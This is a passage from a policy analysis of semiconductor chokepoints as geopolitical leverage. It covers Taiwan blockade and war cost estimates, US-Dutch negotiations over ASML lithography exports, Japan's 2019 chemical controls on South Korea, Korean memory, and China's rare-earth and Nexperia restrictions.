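An 11 percent loss would hurt China badly, but a large global loss isn't necessarily a strong deterrent, because countries such as South Korea and Japan would bear part of it. Their losses would help deter Beijing mainly if they made other countries more willing to resist China, and they might instead make those countries less willing, as in the RAND exercise.

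A full blockade would reduce China's GDP by an estimated 8.9 percent, and going on to war would add only about 2 points to that loss. The US loss would roughly double, from 3.2 percent in a blockade to 6.6 percent in a war. On these estimates, the economic damage gives Beijing a strong reason not to impose a full blockade, but much less reason to avoid war once it has imposed one.

China would also lose nearly three times as large a share of its economy as the United States in a blockade. This is compatible with RAND's pessimism about American endurance, because the side that loses less can still give in first. If Beijing would accept a loss of 10 percent for unification and Washington would accept only 3 percent to keep Taiwan self-governing (both invented figures), Washington would yield first. The model's estimate of the American loss might also be too low, because a blockade could crash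 an AI-driven stock market.

### How much of the damage comes from chips

Bloomberg Economics starts from Taiwan's share of production capacity in 2024, which was 62 percent for the most advanced logic chips (chips that process data, unlike memory chips) and 31 percent for less advanced ones. It assumes that factories using chips cut their output by about the same percentage as their chip supply falls. Under a blockade, production of smartphones and other advanced electronics drops by 60 percent, and production of cars and home electronics by 30 percent. In a war, China also stops exporting its own chips, and the drops outside China are 75 percent for advanced electronics and 65 percent for cars and home electronics. China's factories face a smaller shortage of 30 percent because they can use the chips China no longer exports.

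War would also end trade between the United States and China, close ports and frighten investors. For each industry, the model counts the damage from lost exports or from missing chips, whichever is larger, instead of adding them. Suppose a carmaker would lose 65 percent of its output to the chip shortage and 40 percent to lost exports. The model counts a 65 percent loss, but the carmaker would have lost 40 percent even with all the chips it wanted, so the shortage adds only 25 percentage points.

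Industries that use chips directly account for 5.3 percent of world output. If they all lost 75 percent of their production, the direct loss would be roughly 4 percent of world output, out of the 9.6 percent for the whole war. Their suppliers, such as steelmakers who sell to car factories, would add to that loss. The loss of chips is therefore a large part of the cost of a war, but probably not most of it. In a blockade, by contrast, Bloomberg Economics attributes the damage largely to the loss of chips, and trade tensions matter less.

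These estimates partly support Chan's argument that losing some chip plants would be minor for China beside the rest of the damage from a war. Chips matter more than he allowed, but much of China's loss would come from the collapse of its trade with America and America's allies, whether or not Taiwan made chips. Chips seem to do more to discourage a long, complete blockade.

China might avoid much of that loss with a selective blockade. Bloomberg Economics notes that Chinese forces running a customs inspection might stop only some ships. They could let in enough fuel and chemicals to keep the fabs working, and allow chip exports to customers whose governments stayed neutral. Taiwan could respond by halting exports itself, but it would then be depriving the world of chips.

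All of these estimates rest on debatable assumptions. The analysts assume the war and the blockade each last a year, though they think a war of a few months is plausible and a blockade would probably end much sooner. Stockpiles could soften the shortage, but the world's loss in a war would exceed 15 percent if every industry that depends on chips stopped completely. The model also leaves out nuclear weapons, attacks on either country's homeland and a Chinese ban on exports of critical minerals.

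An earlier estimate, Bloomberg Economics' *Xi, Biden and the $10 Trillion Cost of War Over Taiwan*, assumed that a war would cut production of advanced electronics by 85 percent rather than 75, because it would also disrupt chipmaking in South Korea. Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) gives similar totals for a war and a blockade, but takes them from Bloomberg, so they aren't independent confirmation. It lists the European Union and Southeast Asia among the worst-hit after Taiwan, whereas Bloomberg's figures show much larger losses for South Korea and Japan than for Europe.

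### Why Beijing might attack anyway

China might attack even if it believed all these numbers. CFR's *Will China's Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?* accepts that chips help restrain China by raising the cost of using force. But it argues that China cares more about keeping unification possible than about that cost, and would almost certainly attack if Taiwan formally declared independence.

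The prospect of losing a tenth of its economy might persuade Beijing to put off an invasion it was considering because American forces were busy elsewhere, but it probably wouldn't prevent one meant to stop Taiwan from separating for good. Bloomberg Economics names a move towards independence as the most likely trigger for a full-scale attack, so the silicon shield is likely to be weakest in the crisis most likely to start a war.

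China could also try to gain control of the industry without fighting. *Silicon Hegemon* (Collins and Erickson, 2023) considered this possibility after the American export controls. It might appeal to Beijing because, in RAND's peaceful scenario, the fabs and their engineers would be unharmed and foreign customers would have little choice but to keep buying. Washington might extend its export controls to Taiwan, as Bloomberg Economics suggests, but that would cut American companies off from their main supplier.

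Pham and Scholten think the supply network could also deter pressure short of war, provided governments make clear what would trigger retaliation and what would end it. This would be difficult in practice because several of the suppliers are European. Szatkowski and Manea treated economic exposure to China as one of the main constraints on European governments in their exercise. An invasion might overcome those governments' reluctance to retaliate, but a gradual tightening of customs checks might not.

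### What AI has changed

The AI boom has given the United States a much bigger stake in Taiwan than it had when Addison was writing about personal computers. If dependence does bring protection, Taiwan's claim to it is now stronger than ever. TSMC's ten largest customers are together worth $14 trillion, according to Bloomberg Economics, and the biggest American technology companies make up more than 30 percent of the S&P 500. Losing the fabs would stop most of the supply of new AI processors and could set off a stock market crash and a slump in investment.

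It's harder to argue that AI has given Beijing an equally strong reason for restraint. China has only about 15 percent of the world's high-end AI computing power, according to figures Pham and Scholten cite, so halting TSMC's production would hurt the American AI industry far more than the Chinese one. A government that saw AI as a race might even count that as a benefit of war. Washington has recently reduced this imbalance a little by clearing about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200, a fairly advanced AI chip. The more those companies rely on imported processors, the more China would lose by cutting off the supply.

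A larger American stake also doesn't guarantee American help. Liu notes that the more cautious studies find that economic dependence doesn't automatically lead to reliable military commitments. American companies already relied on Taiwan's fabs for nearly all their AI chips when Donald Trump suggested during his 2024 campaign that Taiwan should "pay insurance" for its defence.

Some Americans don't want Taiwan's chips to commit the United States to defending it. In *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, Goldstein (2026) warns that TSMC's $250 billion investment in ten American plants could help drag the United States into a war with a nuclear-armed China. He accepts that the plants should in theory make the country less dependent on Taiwan. But he thinks the investment may come to look like a "large bribe" for protection, and that guarding factories in Taiwan can't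 justify a war.

Goldstein fears that American business interests could bring American forces into a war over Taiwan, and Taiwan hopes for the same thing. His argument matters for deterrence even if no president adopts it, because Beijing has to guess what Washington would do. A visible American debate about whether chips are worth a war gives China some reason to think the United States will decide they are not.

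The belief that chips deter an invasion may also have weakened Taiwan's other defences. Defense Priorities, an American think tank that favours military restraint, says Taipei's belief in this "silicon shield" has likely contributed to its low defence spending. Other causes are at least as plausible. Bloomberg Economics points to an opposition-controlled legislature that has resisted bigger defence budgets, and to voters who prefer social spending. But if the belief has reduced defence spending even modestly, Taiwan has fewer of the mines and missiles that would make an invasion less likely to succeed, whatever Beijing thinks about chips.

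## Dutch control of lithography machines in bargaining with the United States

The evidence on Taiwan's chips mostly concerns a war that hasn't happened. The Netherlands offers a more direct test of leverage over the AI leader, because it has spent years bargaining with the United States over ASML's lithography machines, and some of the officials involved have since described what influenced them.

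Writers disagree about how much power ASML gives its home country. Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025), in a legal study of the contest over chips, wrote that its machines give Europe "great leverage". Tech Policy Press' *Why ASML’s Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn’t Give Europe Strategic Control* is more sceptical, because ASML sells almost everything in Asia and the United States, and Washington can impose its own rules on the company. Dylan, a Harvard scholar who used to lead policy work at the UK AI Security Institute, tried to settle the matter in *Challenges to Chokepoints* (2026) by interviewing former senior American and Dutch officials about the export-control talks of 2022 to 2024. Dylan counts a chokepoint as leverage only if the risk of losing access to it changes or limits what a leading power does.

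ASML is close to the best chokepoint a middle power could have, because its EUV machines are so hard to replace. Each machine makes its light by hitting droplets of tin with a laser 50,000 times a second, heating them to 220,000 degrees Celsius. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine has to steer it through a vacuum with mirrors that only the German company Zeiss makes. Developing the technology cost an estimated tens of billions of dollars. Canon of Japan has long worked on stamping patterns onto wafers instead, but hasn't found stamps that last. If the Netherlands gets little leverage from such a product, countries whose products are easier to replace should probably expect even less.

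### What the two governments negotiated

The talks were about exports to China. The Netherlands had already stopped exporting EUV machines there, and the United States now wanted it to restrict an older type, deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines, which can make chips down to about 7 nanometers. The two governments sorted these machines by overlay, a measure of how far each circuit pattern is out of line with the one beneath it.

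| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States restricts exports of 11 types of American chipmaking equipment to China and urges allies to follow |
| January 2023 | President Biden raises DUV machines with Prime Minister Mark Rutte, and the two governments reach an unpublished deal later that month |
| June 2023 | The Netherlands requires export licences for the most precise DUV immersion machines, with an overlay of 1.5 nanometers or less |
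| September 2023 | It grants ASML licences to keep shipping some of them to China until January 2024 |
| October 2023 | The United States claims control over less precise machines, with an overlay of up to 2.4 nanometers, if they are going to advanced Chinese fabs |
| January 2024 | The Netherlands revokes licences for two of ASML's most precise models |
| September 2024 | It introduces its own licences for the less precise machines, so the American rule no longer applies to them |
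| December 2024 | The United States uses its foreign direct product rule to control shipments of ASML machines to China from third countries |

The Dutch government announced its plans in March 2023, after what Euronews (2023) described as months of American lobbying. A few months earlier, its trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, had said that Washington couldn't simply impose such changes "because the Americans need us too".

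### What the Dutch seem to have gained

Dylan concluded from the interviews that the Dutch wouldn't have acted when they did without American pressure. One former American official said the United States was "forcing them to". The Dutch had a lot to lose, since China bought 70 percent of the DUV immersion machines ASML sold in 2024, and the company spent €16 billion on suppliers that year, mostly in the Netherlands and the rest of the European Union. The two governments therefore wanted different things, so their talks are a reasonable place to look for leverage.

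The United States appears to have accepted losses to its own companies to get Dutch help. Its October 2022 export controls hurt American equipment makers, especially Lam Research, before the Dutch had agreed to anything. Alan Estevez, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, publicly called the controls a "down payment". CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* describes the move as a gamble, because Dutch and Japanese companies could have taken over the sales that American companies gave up.

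The Dutch also gained time to sell to China. ASML reportedly shipped 21 DUV machines there in October 2023 and 16 more in November, nearly a year after the deal. China's share of the company's sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 29 percent in 2023. Even the American rule of October 2023 helped the Dutch, who could tell Beijing that Washington was coercing them.

Dylan then gives reasons to doubt that ASML's importance won these concessions. Washington wouldn't have introduced the October 2022 controls unless it expected them to slow Chinese chipmaking, so it may well have wanted them anyway. The two sides had agreed the timetable for the January deal in advance. And when American officials found out how many machines ASML was shipping under its new licences, the Dutch soon revoked some of those licences.

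The shipments also embarrassed the Dutch government, which hadn't expected so many. Rutte reportedly reprimanded ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, in person, and an American official recalled Wennink blaming the Dutch government when Washington complained. The government can hardly threaten to adjust the supply gradually if it doesn't know what ASML is shipping.

Some of what the Dutch did achieve was due to factors other than lithography. The former officials mentioned Rutte's personal attention, a small team of Dutch experts who could argue the technical details, and close cooperation between the government and ASML in negotiations, though the two later quarreled. A country without a chokepoint could copy these.

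### Nobody mentioned Dutch retaliation

The United States could have used the foreign direct product rule from the beginning, without waiting for Dutch agreement. One former official called the rule a "pistol on the table", and another said using it would have been very easy. When Dylan asked why the United States had held back, most pointed to the value of alliances, which Biden had promised to repair. Some worried that allied companies would remove American parts from their products to escape American rules, a fear the Centre for European Reform also described (CER, 2024).

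No former American official gave the risk of Dutch retaliation as a reason for waiting. They knew that ASML was a chokepoint, but they don't seem to have considered, when making the decision, that the Dutch might use it against the United States.

Suppose voluntary Dutch controls are worth 10 to Washington, while imposing its own controls is worth 7 because doing so would anger allies and lead companies to remove American parts. Washington should then concede at most 3 to get Dutch agreement. Now suppose Washington also sees a 10 percent chance that the Dutch will respond by cutting off machines, a loss of 20. That risk lowers the value of imposing controls to 5, so the Dutch can ask for concessions worth up to 5. The former officials' answers suggest that they put this chance close to zero, which would leave the Dutch little to bargain with beyond the advantage of voluntary controls over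 imposed ones.

### American technology inside a Dutch machine

American companies and laboratories helped create EUV lithography, and ASML still depends on them. After Congress cut funding for EUV research in 1996, Intel set up a consortium to continue it. ASML began working with the consortium in 1999 and later bought Silicon Valley Group, the leading American lithography company, along with its right to use the technology. ASML makes EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy. Its subsidiary Cymer builds the light sources in San Diego, and another Californian subsidiary makes tools that find defects on wafers. The chips that control the machines are also American designs.

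These ties give Washington legal control over some Dutch goods. Under American export law, a foreign product normally needs an American licence to go to China only if controlled American parts make up more than a quarter of its value. A €60 million machine containing €6 million of such parts would be exempt. For the DUV machines covered by the October 2023 rule, Washington reduced that threshold to zero, so any controlled American part triggered the licence requirement. The foreign direct product rule can cover even goods that contain no American parts.

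The law is effective because ASML depends on American parts. If the Dutch government stopped deliveries to American customers, the United States could block exports of Cymer's light sources from California, and ASML couldn't finish new EUV machines for anyone. This would also hurt American companies, which need TSMC and Samsung to get those machines. Dylan calls such an exchange mutually assured destruction "at best", because the United States could then pressure Dutch banks or withhold military protection, and the Dutch have no comparable next step. One interviewee said that using ASML as a weapon would require a tolerance for risk the Dutch had never shown.

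Dylan explains this with the political economist Susan Strange's idea of structural power, the ability to set the terms on which other countries and companies do business. The United States has this power through its dominance of chip design. The Netherlands' monopoly doesn't give it the same power, because the monopoly depends on American permission and parts.

### Three conditions for leverage

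Dylan concludes that a middle power has meaningful leverage only if it meets three conditions:

1. It controls something that leading powers can't easily replace.
2. Losing access would cost the leading power more than it would cost the middle power.
3. It can withstand retaliation, both in the same industry and elsewhere, for as long as it needs to.

EUV lithography machines are hard enough to replace that a Dutch cut-off would hurt the United States. It is less clear that it would hurt the United States more than the Netherlands, and the Dutch are poorly placed to withstand American retaliation.

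The condition about relative losses seems too strict. As with Schelling's driver, a threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the target, because a government that cared enough about the dispute might accept the larger loss. The Dutch would probably risk more to defend an ally's territory than to sell machines to China.

Other interpretations of the interviews are also possible. Dylan doesn't say how many people took part, and former officials may not remember, or want to admit, that a small ally worried them. They also served President Biden, who valued alliances. If his team assumed from the start that the Dutch would cooperate, it never had to consider what would happen if they refused.

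Above all, the Dutch never threatened to cut off American customers. The study is good evidence that owning a chokepoint doesn't automatically make a stronger state cautious, although advocates of such strategies often expect it to. It provides much less evidence about what would happen if a middle power announced a specific demand, prepared for retaliation and began to restrict deliveries.

### Greenland

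The Dutch had a stronger reason to consider such a threat in January 2026, when President Trump was trying to acquire Greenland from Denmark. On 17 January he announced a 10 percent tariff on all goods from the Netherlands and seven other European countries that had sent small numbers of military personnel to the island. The tariff was to begin on 1 February and rise to 25 percent on 1 June, according to Deloitte. DenkWerk, a Dutch think tank, proposed restricting ASML's exports to the United States, which would have openly made the threat that American officials had never worried about.

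European governments preferred more conventional threats. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) explained that the EU could revive €93 billion of retaliatory tariffs it had already prepared. The EU could also use its Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law for responding to economic pressure from other countries, to impose further tariffs or quotas and limit American companies' access to European capital markets and customers. OSW, a Polish research centre, described France as the most assertive of the major member states and said that European leaders hoped to persuade Trump in person at Davos.

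Tariffs suited the EU better than a restriction on ASML because the EU sets them for all its members, so no single country is responsible for them. Export licences are mainly a national matter, as Tech Policy Press points out. If the Dutch government had stopped ASML's shipments, Washington could have blamed the Netherlands, and the other European governments would have had to decide how much of the damage to share.

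On 21 January, Trump dropped the planned tariffs and announced the framework of a deal on Greenland after meeting NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, in Davos. Rutte had negotiated over ASML's machines as Dutch prime minister. Trump's reasons aren't certain. American share prices had fallen sharply the day before, and the EU's tariffs were nearly ready. OSW had noted that American judges might strike down the president's power to impose his own tariffs, and that a resolution in Congress sought to restrict the use of force in Greenland, though it doubted that supporters could overcome a veto. The former Danish foreign minister Jeppe Kofod warned on the German broadcaster DW (2026) that taking the island against Denmark's will would end NATO. Trump may also have thought the framework gave him enough.

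European resistance as a whole may have helped in this episode, but the episode doesn't show that control over ASML's machines did. No European government is known to have threatened to withhold them. Trump might privately have worried that one would, but nothing he or his officials said publicly suggests this.

Restricting exports to the United States would also have been a poor way to threaten American AI. Most of the processors in American data centers come from TSMC's fabs in Taiwan, which would have kept receiving Dutch machines. The restriction would have affected fabs in the United States, including Intel's and TSMC's plants in Arizona, which might have worried a president who wanted chipmaking to return home. To threaten American AI companies' main source of chips, the Dutch would have had to cut off Taiwan, which had nothing to do with the dispute over Greenland.

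### Withholding machines or withholding service

A chipmaker can still make many chips with the machines it already has after deliveries of new ones stop. Chinese companies have several hundred DUV machines, and AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) projected that these would print millions of high-end chips for AI processors in 2026, despite years of restrictions on more advanced equipment.

Withholding service affects machines already installed in fabs. According to Domino Theory's *Dutch Aim to Create Strategic Autonomy With Chip Gear Export Controls*, DUV machines need regular maintenance, calibration, software updates and replacement of important parts, and ASML holds the tools and knowledge for this work. ASML stations engineers with its customers' machines, and some of their skills, such as rewiring the area around an EUV light source's nozzle, can be learned only through experience.

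If ASML stops servicing a customer's machines, it reduces the chips the customer can make today, while stopping deliveries mostly reduces what the customer can make later. For example, a chipmaker with 100 machines might expect to add 20 in the next year. If ASML stops deliveries, the chipmaker ends the year with 100 machines instead of 120, or 17 percent fewer than planned. If ASML also stops service and a tenth of the working machines fail every three months, only about 66 are left, 45 percent fewer than planned. The failure rate is invented, and engineers could slow the decline by taking parts from broken machines.

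*Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026) compares a halt to maintenance of lithography machines in China with the 2025 shortages, when China blocked exports of Nexperia chips and carmakers ran short within weeks. A halt to maintenance would probably take longer to disrupt production, because a car factory uses up chips every day, whereas a lithography machine can run for some time before it needs a part that the fab doesn't have in stock.

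The Dutch could credibly threaten to withhold service because they could do it in small, reversible steps, such as delaying a software update or a shipment of parts until Washington gave way. But ASML has large operations in the United States, and Washington could probably order its American staff to keep working and take over parts stored there. The Dutch would have more control over servicing in Taiwan, but cutting it off would damage TSMC and all its customers, including European ones.

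### Washington's own plan for ASML's service engineers

In 2026 American politicians tried to use ASML's servicing against China. The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in April, would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking tools in China. If they didn't, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). The bill would remove much of the discretion officials had under Biden to spare an ally for the sake of good relations.

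The proposed US MATCH Act would ban exports of all immersion DUV machines to China, while the Netherlands now restricts only some of them, according to van Gerven's *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls* (2026). IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimated that up to $9 billion in sales was at risk. ASML expected China to provide about a fifth of its revenue in 2026, down from nearly a third in 2025.

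The Dutch had already made concessions that were supposed to protect this business. Sanne van der Lugt, a China specialist quoted in IO+'s *ASML, The Netherlands or the EU*, says the Netherlands agreed to block EUV exports in 2018 as part of a deal that it wouldn't need to limit DUV machines. Within five years Washington asked for limits on DUV machines, and then for tighter ones. This fits the argument by Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro that powerful states struggle to promise credibly that they will stop at one demand. It also gives the Dutch a reason to resist now, since Washington might demand more even if they match the new American rules.

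Dutch resistance has consisted of lobbying and reassurance. On 23 June the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, went to Washington to argue against the bill and, on the same trip, joined the American-led Pax Silica initiative. Gore-Langton explains that the cabinet hoped to convince Congress by appearing to be a reliable partner. The Dutch do sometimes refuse the American government or American companies. In May they blocked an American takeover of Solvinity, which runs the country's official login system, but that decision protected Dutch data without interrupting anything Americans relied on.

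Dutch objections became sharper in November, when the bill's supporters in Congress wanted to attach it to the annual defence bill. Sjoerdsma told the Dutch parliament that the country "will not be dictated to", but that the cabinet was preparing for the bill to pass (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China*). Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" (Xinhua, 2026, *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill*). Germany has its own interest because Zeiss and the laser maker Trumpf supply ASML.

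On 4 December Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill extremely unwise and said his cabinet would follow the Dutch parliament in writing to Congress, according to Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML* (2026). He spoke of solidarity from several European countries but didn't threaten to withhold machines, parts or service from American fabs.

If Congress passes the bill, the Dutch could copy the American controls within 150 days, much as they did in September 2024, and at least keep licensing in The Hague. They could also refuse and let Washington apply the controls directly. ASML would lose most of the same Chinese sales either way, unless the Dutch were prepared to retaliate.

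## Cutting off Japanese materials, Korean memory and Taiwanese chips

The Dutch never withheld machines from American customers, so their talks with Washington can't show what happens when a supplier restricts something chipmakers need. Japan did this to South Korea in 2019, and Taiwan briefly tried it on South Africa in 2025. Both targets were much weaker than the United States, so they should have been easier to pressure.

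### Japan's three chemicals

In October 2018 South Korea's Supreme Court ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans they had forced to work during the Second World War. Japan insisted that a 1965 treaty had settled such claims. On 1 July 2019 it announced that exporters would soon need a separate licence for each shipment of three chemicals to South Korea. The three were photoresist, which chipmakers use to print circuits; hydrogen fluoride, which they use to etch and clean wafers; and fluorinated polyimide, which goes mainly into displays and printed circuits.

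Japan seemed to have great leverage. In *The South Korea-Japan Trade Dispute in Context*, Goodman, Kim and VerWey (2019) calculated that each month South Korea bought $33.6 million of the chemicals from Japan and exported $8.4 billion of chips and display parts that depended on them. A complete stoppage would have cost Korean exporters about 250 times as much as Japanese ones. Stocks were small because photoresist keeps for only three to six months. A factory that switches to another supplier's photoresist also needs months of testing.

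The feared stoppage did not happen. After 100 days of the restrictions, the Korean technology newspaper ETNews reported that Samsung and SK hynix had avoided any setback to production. Japan began approving shipments in August, and *Responding to Semiconductor Supply Chain Disruptions* (Kim, 2024) found that Japan never enforced a ban. South Korea's chip exports fell at the end of 2019, but demand for memory was weak then, so the drop may have had nothing to do with the chemicals.

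The threat did change what Korean companies bought. Kim compared imports from Japan with their average over the previous 18 months.

| Chemical | Change in July 2019 | Average change, July 2019 to December 2020 | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photoresist | +92% | +10% | Stockpiling |
| Fluorinated polyimide | +9% | −17% | Some of both |
| Hydrogen fluoride | −83% | −88% | Switching suppliers |

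In Kim's model, a buyer that fears a cut-off stockpiles, while the extra paperwork gives it a reason to buy elsewhere. Which effect is stronger depends largely on how much it already buys from the threatening country. Japan supplied about 94 percent of South Korea's photoresist imports but only 43 percent of its hydrogen fluoride. Companies seem to have responded in the same way for some chemicals that Japan hadn't restricted, in case it restricted those next. A supplier that threatens to restrict one input may therefore lose some of the leverage it has from other inputs.

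Makioka and Zhang (2024), in *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade*, compared Japan's sales of the three chemicals to South Korea with its sales of similar products and its sales to other countries. They estimate that the controls cut hydrogen fluoride exports by 96.8 percent in the first three months. They found no clear fall in photoresist exports, but customs statistics are unreliable here because the controls mainly covered photoresist for EUV machines, which made up less than 1 percent of its customs category by quantity.

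Samsung got around the photoresist controls by buying six to ten months' supply from Belgium. The seller was a joint venture of JSR, a Japanese chemical company, so Samsung hadn't really replaced its Japanese supplier. Japan's controls didn't stop a Japanese company from selling photoresist it made in other countries, whereas the American foreign direct product rule can restrict sales by foreign factories. In December 2019 Japan also relaxed its licensing of some photoresist.

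South Korea replaced Japanese hydrogen fluoride more successfully. By January 2020 the Korean company Soulbrain could mass-produce it at high purity, and imports from Taiwan and the United States rose. *Firm Responses to Export Controls* (Baek, Hayakawa and Park, 2026) found that Korean companies able to make the restricted materials expanded their production capacity without increasing research spending. This suggests they already had much of the necessary knowledge but had lacked a reason to build. An AI leader would have a harder time finding a new source of EUV machines.

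South Korea's overall reliance on Japan for materials, parts and equipment fell only from 16.9 percent in 2019 to 13.9 percent in 2024, according to The Korea Times' *Korea to reduce reliance on Japanese materials affected by China's export control* (2026). Japan's direct losses were also small. It had sold South Korea about $73 million of hydrogen fluoride in 2018, so an 88 percent fall would cost it about $64 million a year. Korean shoppers' boycott of Japanese beer, clothes and holidays probably did more damage.

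It's harder to say whether Japan got what it wanted. Officially, it was responding to lax Korean controls on sensitive goods, so it couldn't openly offer to lift the restrictions in return for a settlement over forced labour. Chan's idea of deniable delays at TSMC has the same problem. South Korea complained to the World Trade Organization and announced that it would end a military intelligence agreement with Japan. It didn't offer to compensate the victims through a Korean foundation until March 2023, under a new president who wanted better relations with Tokyo. Japan lifted the controls that year. The restrictions may have made a settlement more attractive, but pressure that takes nearly four years and a change of government to produce a concession would be of little use against an AI leader.

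### Taiwan's export controls

In June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, and SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker, to a list of organisations that Taiwanese companies can't supply without a licence. The listing was a weak test of leverage because American rules had already stopped TSMC from making chips for Huawei in 2020, and Taiwan didn't offer to remove either company in return for a change in Chinese policy. It mainly closed gaps in controls that Washington had started, so Taiwan could expect American approval.

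Taiwan decided on its own to restrict chip exports to South Africa. South Africa, which has no formal relations with Taiwan, wanted to downgrade Taiwan's representative office and move it from Pretoria, the seat of government, to Johannesburg. On 23 September 2025 Taiwan announced that most chip exports to South Africa would need advance approval, under a plan covering 47 products. Bloomberg's *Taiwan Curbs Chip Exports to South Africa in Rare Power Move* (2025) called this the first time Taiwan had used its chip industry as a weapon against a country closely allied with China.

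Taiwan suspended the controls two days later. Its foreign ministry said South Africa had asked for talks, but BusinessTech's *Taiwan hits pause on South African restrictions* (2025) attributed the reversal to Taiwan's discomfort with using chips this way. Both explanations may be true. The controls were not due to start until late November, according to Crest Africa's *Taiwan Halts Planned Semiconductor Export Restrictions on South Africa*, so South Africa hadn't lost any shipments when it asked for talks.

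A request for talks isn't a concession on the office, and Taiwan evidently didn't think the dispute was over. In November its foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, said chip controls were still "among the options under assessment" (Bloomberg, *Taiwan Says It Is Assessing the Future Use of Chip Export Curbs*, 2025). The quick suspension also weakened Taiwan's credibility somewhat. If it hesitates to inconvenience a small customer over the location of an office, Washington has little reason to expect it to cut off Nvidia.

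### Korean memory in talks with Washington

South Korea has much more leverage. SK hynix and Samsung make over four-fifths of the world's high-bandwidth memory, and buyers were competing for it in 2026. In October 2025, SK hynix said customers had already claimed all its memory output for 2026. If both companies stopped deliveries, Micron, the American producer, would have to make more than five times as much as it does now to replace the lost supply.

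Yet in 2026 it was Washington that made the demands:

- In July an industry source said the United States wanted part of Korean chipmakers' profits from the AI boom, as described in *US seeks share of Korean chipmakers' 'excess profits'* (Lee, 2026).
- In September Seoul confirmed that building chip plants in America was part of the two countries' tariff talks. South Korea had already secured a promise of chip tariffs no worse than its competitors', which Stan (2026), in *South Korea confirms chip investment talks with US as tariff threat grows*, pointed out is parity and not an exemption.
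- In November the US Trade Representative proposed a total tariff of 15 percent on Korean goods. Yi (2026), in *President defends state backing for chip industry against US tariff scheme*, reported that this could rise to 25 percent if talks didn't settle American complaints about an oversupply of chips.

*South Korea Pushes Back as US Threatens 25% Tariffs Over Chip Buildout* (Faisal, 2026) reports that President Lee Jae Myung answered the tariff threat by defending South Korea's plan to make more chips, saying the world had too few, not too many. He did not hint that Americans might get less memory, as a president using it as leverage would have.

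SK hynix's subsidiary Solidigm dropped plans to spend about $45 billion on two plants in New York after struggling to get American approval to send equipment to its factory in Dalian, China, according to *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* (Lee, 2026). If Solidigm meant the cancellation as pressure, it was withholding an investment that Washington wanted, which is safer than withholding chips that American companies need. But it may simply have decided that the project was too risky. The plants would have made flash memory for storage, so cancelling them didn't directly affect AI processors.

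Seoul would find it hard to threaten a memory embargo, partly because South Korean factories depend on American equipment. Koo (2025), in *Navigating Shifting Tides*, writes that the United States controls nearly 90 percent of the market for advanced chipmaking equipment, while Makioka and Zhang give three American companies 40 percent of the whole equipment market. Koo's figure makes more sense as a measure of what Washington can restrict than of what American companies sell. Even a 40 percent share would be enough for Washington to stop a modern fab, because a fab needs many kinds of machine.

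Samsung and SK hynix also need American permission to equip their plants in China. Koo warns that without it they might have to halt production there. In 2025 Washington decided to end their standing permissions, then replaced them with yearly approvals, so it can ask for something in return each year.

South Korea's alliance with the United States is a bigger obstacle, because the country relies on it for protection against a nuclear-armed North Korea. Chips also make up about a fifth of South Korea's exports. A Korean government would therefore risk its security and its largest industry to win a dispute over tariffs. It might take that risk if an AI leader threatened its independence, but it would then have to start an embargo without having practised one.

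An embargo aimed at American companies would also have to cover Taiwan, where TSMC joins most of the memory to processors. Seoul would need to either cut off TSMC or make it promise not to use Korean memory in American orders, and then check that it kept the promise.

Restricting only part of the supply would be easier, and during a shortage it might even be profitable. If Korean companies delivered 10 percent less and the price rose by 20 percent (both invented figures), their revenue would rise by 8 percent (0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08). Long-term contracts would reduce the gain, and Micron would also benefit from the higher price. Still, a small cut costs the country imposing it much less during a shortage than in a normal market. It would be difficult to persuade Washington that the cut was a political signal and not profiteering, which American officials already suspect.

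### What China won with rare earths and Nexperia

China's export controls in 2025 show what a stronger state can do with a similar tool. On 4 April, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare-earth metals and the magnets made with them. Its magnet exports in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier. Ford closed a Chicago car factory for a week because of a magnet shortage. In June the two governments agreed that China would approve more licences, and the United States soon lifted new restrictions on chip design software.

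In October China added more metals to its export restrictions and claimed control over some foreign products that contained even traces of its rare earths, much as the United States does with American technology. Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff. After he met Xi Jinping on 30 October, China suspended the October rules for a year. The United States suspended a rule that had extended its export restrictions to blacklisted companies' subsidiaries, and cut one of its tariffs on China from 20 to 10 percent. The deal also covered other issues, including Chinese purchases of soybeans, so rare earths don't fully explain the US concessions. But within months Washington gave up things it had wanted to keep, which none of the middle powers' restrictions achieved.

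China's position was strong because it processes about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, and car and weapons makers had few other suppliers. Akimitsu shows that reserves are less concentrated than refining, so other countries could break the monopoly by building refineries. The Pentagon started doing so in July 2025, when it agreed to buy a stake in the American producer MP Materials. Like Japan in 2019, China gave its customers a reason to find another supplier, but it won concessions before they could.

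A smaller dispute involved Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government took powers over Nexperia because it feared that the company's chief executive was moving technology and production to China. On 4 October China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, which package about 70 percent of its chips. These chips often cost only a few cents, but carmakers can't finish a car without them and need months to approve a replacement. Honda cut production in North America later that month.

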